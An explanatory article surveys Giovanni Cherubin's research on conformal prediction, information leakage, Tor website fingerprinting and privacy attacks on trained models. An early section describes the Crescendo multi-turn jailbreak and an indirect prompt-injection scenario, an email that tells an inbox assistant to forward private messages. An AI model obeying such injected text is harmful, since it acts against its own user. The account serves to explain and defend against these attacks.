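# Giovanni Cherubin's research on machine learning privacy, prompt injection and jailbreaks

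## Who Giovanni Cherubin is and where his work began

Giovanni Cherubin is a senior researcher at Microsoft who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Most of his papers study how much information a system leaks to the best possible attacker, what a trained model reveals about its training data, or how to protect applications built on language models from hostile text. He wrote nearly all of them with co-authors. He first worked on conformal prediction, which attaches a guaranteed error rate to the output of a learning algorithm.

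Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, also at Microsoft, wrote the Crescendo paper, which people sometimes credit to Cherubin. Crescendo is a jailbreak for large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text in answer to a prompt. A jailbreak is user input that makes an LLM produce output its developer or operator meant it to refuse, and Crescendo is called multi-turn because it spreads over several messages. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) found that a gradually escalating conversation could defeat the safety training of the models they tested, including the ChatGPT and Gemini models of that time. The paper came out in April 2024, and Russinovich and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. People probably credit Cherubin because he has worked with Salem and Russinovich. In September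 2025, dblp's *Giovanni Cherubin*, his entry in a computer science bibliography, didn't list the Crescendo paper, but it listed four projects with Salem and one with Russinovich, the prompt injection contest LLMail-Inject.

### Career and public statements

Cherubin took his PhD at Royal Holloway, University of London, under Alex Gammerman, one of the founders of conformal prediction. His thesis, *Black-box Security* (2019), examined how to measure what a system leaks using only its inputs and outputs. The same question also led to F-BLEAU, a tool for measuring leaks. As a student he spent time at Cornell Tech, at HP Labs in Bristol and with INRIA researchers at the École polytechnique near Paris. According to his Microsoft staff profile, *Giovanni Cherubin*, he was then a postdoctoral fellow at EPFL in Lausanne (2018–20) and a research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national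 institute for data science and AI (2020–21), and joined Microsoft in 2022.

His talks and interviews stay close to the papers. In January 2019 he spoke at a workshop on AI for health run by two United Nations agencies, the ITU and the World Health Organization. His slides, *Measuring the Security of Machine Learning models* (Cherubin, 2019), include an invented hospital model that predicts tuberculosis. An attacker who knows a patient's other details tries both values for the patient's HIV status. The model's confidence is 64% with "false" and 94% with "true", so the attacker infers that the patient has HIV. Cherubin concluded that developers need to measure how much a model leaks before they release it, and that they can do so without understanding how it works inside. He also gave a 54-minute talk on measuring leakage for the Alan Turing Institute. Class Central's *Measuring the Leakage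 of a Black-Box Using Machine Learning* describes the talk as a mix of learning theory and attacks on anonymity systems.

Cherubin's one podcast appearance is with Salem on The BlueHat Podcast, a Microsoft security series. In the episode, *Deciphering Privacy in the Age of AI*, they discuss how to find privacy threats in machine learning models, how privacy relates to information leakage, and how academia and industry view privacy differently.

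### Attackers, victims and threat models

A security claim needs a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Without one, "this defence works" has no definite meaning. For example, the two main attacks on LLM applications both use text to make a model misbehave, but they call for different protection.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. They take a request that the developer wants the model to refuse and reword it until the model complies. Any harm falls on the company that runs the service or on a third party whom the output is used to hurt.

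In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in data that an LLM reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the instructions make it act against the user's wishes. Suppose an assistant summarises someone's inbox and can also send mail. A stranger could send that person an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward private messages elsewhere, and the user may never notice. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent this, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request when it comes from the user.

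Threat models also differ in how much the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it. A filter that stops every attack in a fixed collection may still fail against someone who has read its description and rewrites the attack until it passes, so tests against such collections tend to overstate how well a defence works. Cherubin's research on leakage instead starts with the strongest possible attacker.

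### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor returns a set of labels, and its user chooses in advance how often the set may leave out the true label. An ordinary classifier instead returns one label, sometimes with a confidence score that can be badly wrong. Vladimir Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gave the theory of conformal prediction its standard form in a 2005 book.

The method starts from a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an example is unusual compared with the others. Almost any model can be used to compute one. In *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi (2021) describe two. One is the distance from the new object to its nearest neighbour with the same label, divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label. The other is the negative of a classifier's confidence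 in the label.

To classify a new object, the predictor tries out each possible label in turn. It attaches the label to the object, adds the pair to the *N* training examples, and computes a score for each of the *N* + 1 examples against the rest. It then computes a p-value:

p = (number of the *N* + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new example's score) / (*N* + 1)

The count includes the new example itself, so p is never zero. The label goes into the set if p is larger than the chosen error level ε.

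Suppose there are 19 earlier examples and exactly one has a score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. A label stays in the set only if p exceeds the error level ε, so this label stays at a 5% level but drops out at 10%, where p equals ε. At 5%, it would drop out only if the new score were higher than all 19 others, which would make p = 1/20 = 0.05.

The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Its only assumption is that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. When the predictor tries the true label, the new example is then one of 20 in random order, so its score is the single highest at most one time in 20. This is true however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces large sets, which are less useful. A set of all the labels, for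 example, always contains the right one but tells the user nothing. The guarantee applies to the error rate over many predictions, so it doesn't mean 95% confidence for each particular patient or program.

### Making it affordable

This original form, known as full conformal prediction, is extremely slow. The usual way to score an example is to train the model on all the others and see how badly it does on the one left out. With 1,000 training examples and ten possible labels, classifying one object takes about 10,000 training runs. Most practitioners use a shortcut called split conformal prediction, which trains the model once on part of the data and computes scores on the rest. It is fast, but the model learns from fewer examples and the prediction sets tend to be larger.

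Cherubin worked on the running time of the full method in two papers. The 2021 paper, written with Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and Martin Jaggi, gets exactly the same answers faster for models that can quickly learn one example and unlearn another. Nearest-neighbour methods are the easiest case, because the score of a training example depends only on its few closest neighbours. The algorithm can compute provisional scores once, in advance. When a test object arrives, it corrects only the scores of examples that have it among their neighbours. With 100,000 training examples, the time for one prediction fell from about two hours to 0.63 seconds. For a type of support vector machine, it fell from more than 24 hours to under seven seconds. Random forests gained much less, from 82 hours to 43 with about 46,000 examples. Their faster version also changes the sampling, so its results can differ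 from the original's. The split method remained faster throughout.

Making a neural network unlearn an example exactly takes a lot of computation. Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) estimate the effect instead in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*, a paper with Cherubin as last author. An influence function uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to predict how the loss on one example would change if another were added to or removed from the training data. The algorithm trains the model once. For each training example, it then takes the current loss, adds the estimated influence of the new example and subtracts the training example's estimated influence on itself. On artificial data with 1,000 training and 100 test points, this cut computing time from about five days to less than one hour, and the p-values were within a thousandth of the exact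 ones.

The approximate full method produced modestly smaller sets than the shortcuts. For one picture of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it returned six labels at a 5% error level. The split method returned seven, and two other alternatives returned eight each. Six labels out of ten is still too many to be very useful, even if the method achieves its intended coverage.

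A more serious drawback is that the proof of coverage needs the exact scores, which the approximation does not have. Abad and his co-authors prove that the error in the scores shrinks as the training set grows, but the proof's conditions include a smooth, convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and a conjecture that they checked only by simulation. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the error rate of the leave-one-out version stayed within two percentage points of a 20% target on 100 test points per model, which is encouraging but not a guarantee. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) objects that such methods lack coverage guarantees and derives an approximation that has them for a family of kernel-based models.

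### Botnets, a Windows service and the trouble with attackers

Cherubin applied conformal prediction to security problems well before he made it faster. His first listed paper, from 2015, used it to study botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal operator. He and six co-authors, including Gammerman, wanted to group samples of bot traffic by behaviour without labels. Conformal clustering reduces each sample to a point, usually in two dimensions, lays a grid over the plane and computes a p-value for every grid position. It then joins positions with high enough p-values into clusters. By choosing ε, the analyst controls how many samples remain outside every cluster, which ordinary clustering methods don't allow. Other researchers continued this work. *A conformalized density-based clustering analysis of malicious traffic for botnet detection* (2020) combines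 conformal prediction with an estimate of how densely the traffic samples lie, to spot infected machines.

Exchangeability may be a mild assumption for handwritten digits, but it fails when an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that differ from past ones in whatever way is useful. The 5% figure then no longer applies to the attacker's inputs. The two papers on computation assume exchangeability and do not discuss an adversary.

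The 2018 work from Cherubin's stay at HP Labs is more useful here because it tests the assumption. In *Exchangeability Martingales for Selecting Features in Anomaly Detection*, Cherubin, Baldwin and Griffin (2018) aimed to detect when malware had taken over a Windows service, a program that runs in the background. An anomaly detector learns only from normal behaviour and raises an alarm at anything that departs from it, so the measurements it uses must be stable under normal conditions. Total processor time isn't stable, because it only goes up, so today's value always looks anomalous compared with yesterday's.

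Their method checks each measurement separately with a betting game. Conformal prediction turns the sequence of values into p-values, which spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the values are exchangeable. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on where the next p-value will fall. If the p-values are evenly spread, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever the betting strategy. If the capital climbs above 20 anyway, the gambler has found a pattern, and the method discards the measurement.

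Cherubin and his co-authors built a service that imitates part of an antivirus program and ran it on a laptop in everyday use. They then made it misbehave in three ways: scanning files, calling a control server, and switching off its own monitoring. The test removed 16 of 88 measurements. With four hours of normal training data, this reduced the detector's false alarms from 1,780 to 775, while the number of anomalous samples it caught fell only from 4,694 to 4,693. Precision, the share of alarms that were justified, rose from 0.725 to 0.858. Most of the advantage disappeared with a full day of training data, so the method mainly helps when normal data are scarce.

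This design partly relies on attacks breaking exchangeability, since the assumption has to hold only for normal behaviour and an attack should show up as a departure from it. The paper adds that attackers can easily disguise the code of malware but may find it hard to make its behaviour look normal, and that a detector with fewer unstable measurements should draw a tighter boundary around normal behaviour. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a pair of two-dimensional plots, which the paper offers only as an aid to intuition. The experiment did not include an evasion attack. An adaptive attacker would know which 72 measurements the detector still uses and could try to keep all of them in their usual range, and the experiment doesn't show how hard that would be. The paper also concedes that some attacks may not be anomalies in the monitored measurements at all.

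In the thesis, Cherubin proposes an adversary who uses the same tool, conformal prediction, to output a set of candidate secrets, with a guarantee on the probability that the set contains the true secret. The assumption is easier to defend in that setting because the analyst generates the examples by querying the system repeatedly. The system has to stay the same between queries, and the analyst can leave it unchanged.

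## Measuring what a system leaks to the best possible attacker

Researchers usually test a defence by running the best known attacks against it, but a defence that passes may still fail against a new attack. Cherubin's work on leakage tries to avoid this problem by estimating how well any attacker could do with a given kind of observation, even using methods not yet invented.

He developed the idea through work on website fingerprinting, which means inferring which website someone visits from the timing, size and direction of encrypted traffic. It is a particular threat to users of Tor, a network that passes traffic through three volunteer-run relays so that no single relay can link a person to a site. The first relay receives the user's address but not the destination. An attacker who watches traffic at the first relay can load a list of sites, record the traffic, and train a classifier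 to recognise the same patterns in other people's visits. The classifier usually uses features, which are summaries of the traffic such as the number of incoming packets.

### The Bayes error

Suppose the attacker sees only how long a page takes to load. Of all the five-second loads, 70% are visits to page A and 30% are visits to page B. The best guess for a five-second load is A, and it is wrong 30% of the time. More computing power doesn't help, because the attacker has nothing else to go on. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over everything the attacker might observe:

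R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ P(s) P(o | s)

Here s is a possible secret (the page) and o is a possible observation. The ideal attacker picks the most likely secret for each observation, and the sum is their chance of being right. Any other attacker with the same observations also has to pick one secret for each, so they can't be right more often. A lower bound on R* is therefore a lower bound on every such attacker's error, whatever algorithm they use.

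Nobody knows these probabilities for real web traffic. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, instead used a result that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967 about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new observation the label of the most similar earlier one. With unlimited data, the nearest earlier observation is practically identical to the new one. In the example, each of the two then has a 70% chance of being page A, so their labels disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, compared with the best possible error of 30%. Cover and Hart proved that, with L labels, the nearest-neighbour error R_NN is at most R*(2 − (L/(L − 1))R*). Solving for R* gives

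R* ≥ ((L − 1)/L) (1 − √(1 − (L/(L − 1)) R_NN))

With 100 equally likely sites and a nearest-neighbour error of 0.5, the lower bound on the error of any attacker using these features is 0.99 × (1 − √(1 − (100/99) × 0.5)), or about 29%. Blind guessing is wrong 99% of the time, whereas the nearest-neighbour classifier already identifies half the visits, so this defence would leak a lot.

### Results for six kinds of Tor traffic

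Cherubin applied the bound to recordings of 100 web pages, each loaded 90 times over Tor. The table gives the lowest error he estimated for any attacker using the best available features. In the first test, the attacker has to identify which of the 100 pages was loaded. In the second, the attacker has to tell one page from all the others, so blind guessing is wrong 50% of the time.

| Defence | How it works | Error bound, 100 pages | Error bound, one page | Extra packets | Extra time |
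|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tor Browser's own shuffling of requests | 6.2% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Decoy Pages | Loads a random second page in the background | 42.6% | 14.7% | 134% | 59% |
| WTF-PAD | Fills unusual gaps with dummy packets | 48.6% | 9.0% | 247% | 0% |
| BuFLO | Sends equal packets at a constant rate for a minimum time | 56.9% | 14.4% | 110% | 79% |
| CS-BuFLO | Adapts BuFLO's rate to the connection | 61.9% | 8.1% | 67% | 576% |
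| Tamaraw | Uses separate constant rates in each direction and rounds up the packet count | 69.0% | 12.7% | 258% | 341% |

Tamaraw did best in the first test, but it made pages take more than four times as long to load. Decoy Pages and BuFLO came out slightly ahead in the second test, but the results varied so much between pages (by 13.7 percentage points either way for BuFLO) that this ranking means little. The averages also hide the worst cases, since no defence had a bound above 2.9% for the page that was easiest to recognise.

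An earlier method, by Xiang Cai and colleagues, assumed an attacker who knows exactly what traffic each page produces and errs only when several pages produce identical traffic. For Tamaraw it gave a minimum error of 91%, but an existing attack had an error of only 86.6% on the same data. Small random differences in timing or size can make such exact comparisons unreliable.

### How far the bound can be trusted

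The bound applies only to the chosen features. Summarising data can never lower the Bayes error, so the raw traffic leaks at least as much as any summary of it, and an attacker with better features may beat the bound. This had already happened by 2017. The bound for Decoy Pages was 77.8% with features from a 2006 attack and 42.6% with features from 2014. Cherubin argued that features had hardly improved since 2014 and might be close to their limit. His figures support this for most of the defences, but the bound for WTF-PAD fell from 60.2% with the 2014 features to 48.6% with features from 2016. Later attacks use neural networks that learn their own features from the traffic.

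The proof also holds only with unlimited data. As Cherubin added training examples, the bound gradually levelled off and always stayed below the error of real attacks using the same features. This is encouraging, but it is again a comparison with known attacks. In theory, raw traffic should give the lowest error, yet in his test the estimates from raw traffic were higher than those from features, so 9,000 page loads were too few. The method is therefore better for comparing defences under the same features than for guaranteeing that a defence is safe.

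### F-BLEAU

In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) extended the approach to any system that takes in a secret and produces an output. The analyst runs the system many times on known secrets and estimates the Bayes error from the results, without examining the system's internals.

Earlier tools counted how often each secret led to each output. This works well if there are few possible outputs. But if a system has 10,000 equally likely outputs, about 37% of them will still not have appeared after 10,000 runs. For those outputs, the estimate falls back on blind guessing, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the output is continuous, such as a response time, the same value may never occur twice, so counting doesn't work.

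Nearest neighbours can help because similar outputs often come from the same secret. If secret A once produced a response time of 3.02 milliseconds, A is a reasonable guess for 3.01. The formal justification is that some learning rules are universally consistent, meaning that their error approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples grows, whatever the underlying probabilities. The nearest-neighbour rule has this property when the number of outputs is finite. For continuous outputs, the analyst takes a vote among several neighbours. The number of neighbours must grow with the number of examples, but more slowly. Cherubin and his coauthors set it to the logarithm of the number of examples.

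Nearest neighbours can need far fewer examples than counting. In one simulated system with 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs and little noise, counting needed 35,016 examples to come within 5% of the true Bayes error, while nearest neighbours needed 333. With more noise, the two methods needed almost the same number (152,904 for counting and 152,698 for nearest neighbours), though voting among several neighbours reduced it to 68,058.

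Cherubin and colleagues also used real check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, at 400 places in San Francisco. A privacy mechanism added random noise to each location and reported one of 115,600 map cells. Neither counting nor the single nearest neighbour came within 10% of the true value, even with 75,000 training examples. Voting came within 5% with about 20,000 to 60,000 examples, depending on the noise.

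Another test used electronic passports. The chips in some European passports took a different amount of time to answer a replayed message if it came from an earlier session with the same passport, so a stranger could track the holder. Other researchers had proposed delaying the answers to hide the difference. On about 1,000 response times with the delay added, an older tool called leakiEst found no evidence of a leak in two of four cases. In those two cases, F-BLEAU's classifiers erred 49.0% and 46.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The F-BLEAU paper calls this leakage "non-negligible". With so few examples, 49.0% could easily be chance. The 46.2% result is stronger evidence of a leak, but F-BLEAU gives no confidence intervals.

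Universal consistency also doesn't establish how many examples are enough. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem says that, averaged over all possible systems, every learning rule does equally well on outputs it hasn't seen. For any two rules, each learns faster than the other on some system. For example, the F-BLEAU paper constructs a system where neighbouring outputs always come from different secrets. On that system, counting needed about 23,000 examples and nearest neighbours about 30,000. F-BLEAU therefore computes several estimates and keeps the one that converges fastest. Even then, an estimate that has levelled off may fall again with more data.

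F-BLEAU's estimate is the error of an actual classifier, so it tends to overstate the Bayes error when data are limited. A large measured leak means that an attack exists, but an analyst may measure almost no leakage simply because they have too few examples.

### Bayes security

The Bayes error depends on the prior, meaning how likely each secret is before the attacker observes anything. Suppose 98 of 100 websites produce identical traffic and each of the other two is unmistakable. If all 100 are equally likely, the best attacker errs 97% of the time and blind guessing errs 99% of the time, so the defence looks nearly perfect. But an attacker who already knows that someone visits one of the two unmistakable sites will always identify which one.

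In *Bayes Security* (2020), presented at the Computer Security Foundations symposium in 2023, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues proposed a measure that covers this case. The measure is the attacker's Bayes error divided by the error of guessing without observations, taken at the prior where this ratio is lowest. A value of 1 means the system leaks nothing. In the example, Bayes security is 0.

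They proved that the worst prior always gives probability one half to each of two secrets, so there is no need to check every possible prior. The proof first shows that the ratio of Bayes error to guessing error is smallest at a prior that spreads probability evenly over some group of secrets, because the Bayes error is a concave function of the prior, while the guessing error consists of linear pieces that meet at exactly those even priors. It then shows that in any even group of three or more, one secret can always be dropped without raising the ratio. Repeating this leaves two secrets, and it can't leave one because there would be nothing to guess.

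For 100 sites, the analyst therefore has to compare only 4,950 pairs. The formula is also simple:

β* = 1 − max over pairs (a, b) of ½ Σₒ |P(o | a) − P(o | b)|

The part after the minus sign is the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If β* is 0.9, an attacker choosing between the two most exposed secrets, when both are equally likely, is right 55% of the time. For any other prior, the attacker's error is at least 0.9 times the guessing error. If the attacker gets two independent observations of the same secret, β* may fall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so repeated visits to a site gradually weaken the protection.

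The result also corrects *Bayes, not Naïve*, which defined its privacy score as the error bound divided by the guessing error and assumed that the score was worst when all pages were equally likely. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues showed that with more than two secrets, an uneven prior can be worse. The 2017 scores are therefore averages over equally likely pages, and particular pairs of pages may have much less protection.

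Bayes security is an average over outputs, which makes it weaker than differential privacy (DP). DP guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of an algorithm's outputs by no more than a set limit. A system that publishes the secret once in 100 uses and otherwise reveals nothing has a Bayes security of 0.99, but the strict form of DP rules it out however high the limit is set. Whether a 1% chance of full exposure is acceptable depends on the secret. The advantage of Bayes security is that it translates directly into an attacker's chance of success, and Cherubin later used it to bound attacks on models trained with DP. It is a demanding standard for websites, because a defence has to make even the smallest and largest pages look alike.

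### Padding the page instead of the packets

In *Website Fingerprinting Defenses at the Application Layer*, Cherubin, Hayes and Juarez (2017) built two defences for onion services, which are websites hosted inside Tor. SecureDrop, whose onion services let whistleblowers contact journalists, had asked them for help. Most earlier defences added dummy packets to the network stream, which may require changes to Tor. The researchers argued that the identifying information comes from the page's contents, such as the number and size of its images, so disguising those contents is simpler.

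Their server-side defence, ALPaCA, adds invisible images to pages, random bytes to the end of image files, and random text to comments in the page's code. One version draws the new sizes at random from those of 5,295 real onion sites, so that each page resembles an average one. In their tests, ALPaCA reduced the accuracy of attacks from 69.6% to 10%. With the random version, the average page took 6.1 seconds to load instead of 4.0 and grew from 175 to 326 kilobytes. ALPaCA can't disguise content that a page loads from other servers, and it is designed for pages that don't generate content on the fly.

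LLaMA, the client-side defence, is a browser add-on, so users don't need the website's cooperation. It delays requests by random amounts and repeats some of them. The attack's accuracy fell from 64% to 31.5%, mostly because of the repeated requests. These figures come from attacks known at the time, so they have the weakness that *Bayes, not Naïve* tries to address. In that paper, Cherubin suggests that one could compute the Bayes error for ALPaCA directly, because its designers know the distributions it samples from.

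Researchers still disagree about whether defences belong at the application or network level. Barman, Siby and colleagues, at EPFL and Cloudflare, found that padding at the network layer is ineffective without information from the application, which supports the 2017 argument. But Juarez has since moved partly towards the opposite view. Lavrentieva, Juarez and Honda (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Network Stacks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, write that defences remain inefficient partly because they run at the application level, where they have limited control over the order and timing of packets. Both views could be right if a good defence needs to know the page's contents and control its packets.

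### Attacks on real Tor traffic

In almost all of these experiments, researchers generated artificial traffic by having an automated browser load a list of home pages. Real people open several tabs, follow links and use different browser versions. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first evaluation with genuine Tor traffic, and it won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security.

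An attacker at the first relay can't see which site a user is visiting, so they have no correct labels to train a classifier on. The researchers got labels by running an exit relay, the last relay in the connection. The exit looks up the site's address for the user, so it sees the domain name but not who is visiting. The researchers used the exit's traffic to update the classifier continuously. A real attacker would then use the classifier at the first relay.

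To protect users, their software replaced every domain name with a code that nobody could reverse without a secret key, which they later destroyed. They kept only a running average of the features for each site and deleted each recording within seconds. At the first relay they recorded only visits by their own automated browser, so they never tried to identify a real user's visits. They consulted Tor's Research Safety Board beforehand. At the end they deleted the trained models, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

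Over one week in July 2020, the exit relay carried 3.9 million visits to 671,149 websites. The attack's accuracy was above 95% when the attacker monitored five popular sites, below 80% with 25, and below 60% with 100. The more sites the attacker monitors, the more likely it is that some other page resembles one of them. Some sites were also much easier to recognise than others. Among the 100 most popular, the attack missed fewer than a quarter of the visits to 45 sites, but more than 90% of the visits to six others.

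A classifier trained on artificial traffic did very badly on real visits. Cherubin and colleagues measured performance by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if an attack finds most visits to the monitored sites with few false alarms. On the most favourable of ten sets of five sites, a classifier trained on real traffic scored 0.52 and one trained on artificial traffic scored 0.03. Even with real training data, scores on other sets were as low as 0.02, so the result depends heavily on the choice of sites.

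The main accuracy figures are for a classifier trained and tested at the exit. In a separate test with the automated browser, moving the classifier to the first relay reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 86.4% for five sites and from 76.2% to 65.1% for 50. This suggests that the main figures somewhat overstate the attacker's accuracy.

Cherubin and his coauthors concluded that monitoring more than a few sites is probably infeasible in the real world. Their evidence is good for the attack they used, Triplet Fingerprinting, but it doesn't bound how well other attacks could do. They point out that a real attacker could store complete recordings and train on them for longer, and they suggest using conformal prediction to improve the attack.

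Later studies continued to replace artificial data with real traffic. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, released GTT23, the first dataset of genuine Tor traffic made for this purpose. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, say the real-world effectiveness of these attacks is still debated. They collected traffic at the first relay, where an attacker would be, and combined real, unlabelled visits with artificial visits to the monitored sites. This design tests false alarms realistically, but it is less informative about how often an attack would recognise a real person's visit to a monitored site, because the study's visits to those sites are artificial.

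## What a trained model reveals about its training data

A trained model leaks information because its weights depend on the records it learned from. Researchers distinguish four main attacks by what the attacker already knows and what they have to guess. In all four, the attacker can inspect the model's weights or at least query the model.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker has to guess | Example |
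|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether it was in the training data | Whether a certain patient's record helped train an HIV clinic's model |
| Attribute inference | Part of a training record | The missing part | A patient's HIV status, given their age and other details |
| Data reconstruction | Little or nothing about the target record | The whole record | A patient's scan |
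| Property inference | Nothing about any particular record | A statistic of the training data | The share of patients who are women |

The harm each attack can do depends on the data. Membership in the HIV clinic's dataset reveals a diagnosis, while membership in a census reveals almost nothing. However, a census record's missing attributes, such as race or age, may be sensitive.

### Privacy games

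Researchers had defined these attacks in many slightly different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), rewrote the definitions as games, a technique from cryptography. A challenger trains the model and an attacker tries to guess a secret. The basic membership game has five moves:

1. The challenger draws *n* training records at random from a population.
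2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks one of the training records. On tails, they draw a fresh record from the population.
4. The challenger trains a model on the *n* training records.
5. The attacker receives the model and the chosen record, and guesses how the coin landed. They also know the training algorithm, *n* and the population's distribution.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. The attacker's advantage is twice their probability of being right, minus one, so an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

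Small changes turn this game into the other attacks. For attribute inference, the challenger hides part of the chosen record and the attacker guesses it. The coin stays so that researchers can compare the attacker's success on training records with their success on fresh ones. An attacker who guesses from general patterns does equally well on both and has no advantage. For reconstruction, the challenger adds one secret record to the training data, gives the attacker all the others, and asks for the secret one. For property inference, the coin decides which of two populations the training data come from, for example one with 30% women and one with 50%, and the attacker gets no record.

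Even a seemingly minor change can spoil a game. For example, some researchers make sure that the fresh record in move 3 is not in the training data. Suppose half the population consists of copies of one record. That record is almost certainly in the training data, so it can come up on heads but almost never on tails. An attacker who guesses "heads" whenever they see it and "tails" otherwise is right about 75% of the time without looking at the model.

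The games also let researchers prove that protection against one attack implies protection against another. For example, anyone who can infer attributes can infer membership with the same advantage. They hide the attribute in the record from the membership game, run the attribute attack on the rest, and guess "member" if the attack finds the right value. Protection against membership inference therefore also protects against attribute inference. The converse is much weaker, because the proof divides the advantage by the number of possible values. If the attribute is an age with 73 possible values, a membership advantage of 0.5 guarantees an attribute advantage of only about 0.007.

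Preventing membership inference doesn't guarantee preventing property inference, or vice versa. An algorithm that publishes only the share of smokers in a large dataset reveals a property of the data but hardly anything about any one person. An algorithm that publishes only a list of randomly assigned patient numbers reveals who is in the data but not how many of them smoke. Differential privacy (DP) doesn't prevent property inference, because it protects individual records and not overall statistics.

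### Reconstructing the one missing record

Salem and colleagues also proved that protection in the membership game doesn't guarantee protection against reconstruction, even though someone who can reconstruct a record presumably also knows that it was in the data. This is possible because the attacker in the reconstruction game knows far more, namely every other training record.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who has the trained model and every training record but one. They showed that for simple models, including linear and logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly. A record's gradient describes how the model's error on that record would change with each of the model's weights. Training such a model to its optimum makes the gradients of all the records add up to zero. The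 attacker can therefore compute the gradients of the known records, take minus their sum to get the missing record's gradient, and use that to calculate the record.

In these models, a record's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by each of its features, ignoring any penalty on large weights. If the model has an intercept, the first feature is always 1, so the first entry of the gradient is the error. Suppose the known gradients of a linear regression with one other feature add up to (2, 6). The missing gradient must be (−2, −6) to bring the total to zero, so the error is −2 and the feature is −6/−2 = 3. If the model predicts 7 for a feature of 3, the label must be 9, because 7 − 9 = −2. The calculation doesn't depend on overfitting, so it also works on models that perform well on new data.

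This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, so Balle and colleagues trained a second neural network to carry out the attack. The attacker takes thousands of other records and, for each one, trains a "shadow" model on that record and the known data. The attacker then trains a reconstructor network to predict each record from the weights of its shadow model, and applies it to the weights of the real model.

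They tested the attack on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 target images, they trained a separate model on that image and a fixed set of 10,000 others (5,000 for CIFAR-10). They measured success mainly by the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. Their benchmark was the most similar image the attacker already had. A reconstruction that is closer to the original than this image must contain information from the model.

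| | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already has | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack using the model's weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the model's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack without knowing the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack worked without heavy overfitting. The MNIST models were over 94% accurate, and their accuracy on training data and new data differed by less than one percentage point. The CIFAR-10 models were only about 40% accurate, but the attack still worked when the researchers raised the number of known images to 50,000 and accuracy rose to about 50%.

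The attack depends on knowing the model's initial weights. Shadow models that start from different weights end up with different final weights, so they stop resembling the real model. Even five million shadow models didn't help on MNIST. An attacker would know the initial weights if the developer had fine-tuned a public model, but usually not if the developer had trained one from scratch.

Balle and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows all the training data except one record is unrealistic. They assume one because a defence that stops such an attacker also stops anyone who knows less, and because the same attacker is implicit in DP. This is a good reason to test defences against the attacker, but the experiments are not good evidence about real attacks. A successful reconstruction shows only that the weights contain enough information for someone who knows the rest of the training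 data to recover the missing record.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

A training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, changing one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the resulting limit on how sure an attacker can become that a record was in the data, for any prior belief. With these values, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 73% sure, and one who starts out 1% sure can become at most 2.7% sure.

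DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the standard way to train neural networks with DP. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, which includes each record with probability *p*.
2. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch, and shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit *C*, the clipping norm.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each entry.
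4. Use the noisy total to update the weights.

Clipping limits how much any one record can change the weights, and added noise hides the change that remains. More noise gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model.

Balle and colleagues tested their reconstruction attack on models trained in this way, but with all the data in every batch. At values of ε too large to stop an equally informed attacker from inferring membership, reconstruction still failed and the models lost almost no accuracy. With strong privacy, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the target.

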